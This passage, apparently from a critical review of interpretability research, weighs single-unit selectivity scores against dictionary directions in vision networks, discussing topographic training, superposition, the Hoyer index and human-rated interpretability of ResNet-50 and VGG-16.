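| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

The groups' relative effect rose by 66%, while the selectivity of single units hardly changed. With 100 classes, a unit would have an $M_u$ of 0.234 or 0.236 if it responded equally to about 34 classes and to no others. Ranka and colleagues point out that $M_u$ describes one unit at a time, so it doesn't measure how several units are arranged.

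The result for groups is less certain than it looks, because the reported *p*-value of less than 0.0001 comes from a test that treats 20 classes in each of three training runs as 60 independent cases. A test on the averages of the three runs gave *p* = 0.08. The title's claim that training concentrates the circuits also needs some qualification, because the average distance between the 16 units on the grid fell only from 10.6, the same as for random units, to 9.9. The study also reports that SAEs needed fewer active entries after topographic training, 1,134 instead of 1,274, but these numbers don't fit the SAE it describes, which allows only 32 at a time.

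The lack of change in single units is also limited evidence. $M_u$ measures class selectivity, so the units could have become easier or harder for people to understand without changing the score. The units are also attention-layer outputs, which don't individually pass through a nonlinear function, so the argument about thresholds gives little reason to expect features to line up with them.

Two networks can have the same score for every unit and still work quite differently. Suppose that each has 16 units that detect parts of a bus. The next layer might combine all 16 into a bus detector in one network, but use each of them for a different purpose in the other.

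The per-unit scores in common use, from IoU to the 2-AFC task, also concern only how the input determines a unit's activation, not how the activation affects the output. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* distinguishes these two kinds of explanation and notes that testing the second will require different methods. This limitation weakens the premise that understanding the units helps us understand the network, even where every feature has its own unit.

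### The case for single units

Units still have practical advantages. They are part of the network, so two researchers who download the same model will score the same units. Using them requires no extra training or choice of dictionary size or sparsity. People also predict their responses well above chance, though probably partly by process of elimination. In layers with a nonlinear function, the network also applies its thresholds to individual units.

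Scoring single units also seems to make models easier to compare, because a comparison based on dictionaries partly reflects how well each dictionary worked. A low score could then come from the model, the dictionary or both.

A comparison based on units is only fair if the models have similar amounts of superposition. Colin and colleagues argue that ResNet-50 and VGG-16 don't. They measured how concentrated each dictionary direction was on a few neurons, using the Hoyer index, which is 1 for a direction that coincides with one neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over all of them. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would have an index of 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would have 0.45. Neither network is close to having one neuron per direction, and ResNet-50 is slightly further from it.

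The choice between neurons and directions also affected which model scored higher. With matched references, people did about equally well on the neurons of the two networks, but 3.6 points better on ResNet-50's directions than on VGG-16's. The MIS, which uses units, ranks VGG-16 above ResNet-50, at 89.3% compared with 87.4%. If ResNet-50 has clearer features but spreads them over more neurons, a per-unit score would hide its advantage.

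This interpretation is plausible but uncertain. Switching from neurons to directions raised ResNet-50's score by 4.5 points more than VGG-16's, with an uncertainty of about 3 points based on the published margins. Those margins account for differences between participants but not for the choice of the 80 neurons. If unit scores vary as much as in the nine-model study, the choice of units alone gives a margin of error of over 4 points when comparing two models, so the 3.6-point lead might not hold for other units.

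The Hoyer index doesn't directly measure superposition either. With only ten directions for 300 images, a single direction may combine several features that have neurons of their own. A "dog" direction could draw on separate neurons for noses, ears and fur, each easy to interpret, and the direction would have a low index without any superposition.

A ranking by unit scores shows how easy each model is to study one unit at a time. Because features may share units, it doesn't show which model has the more understandable features. Scoring units and dictionary directions from the same layers, with several dictionaries per model, would help to show whether a model scores low because its features are obscure or because they share units.
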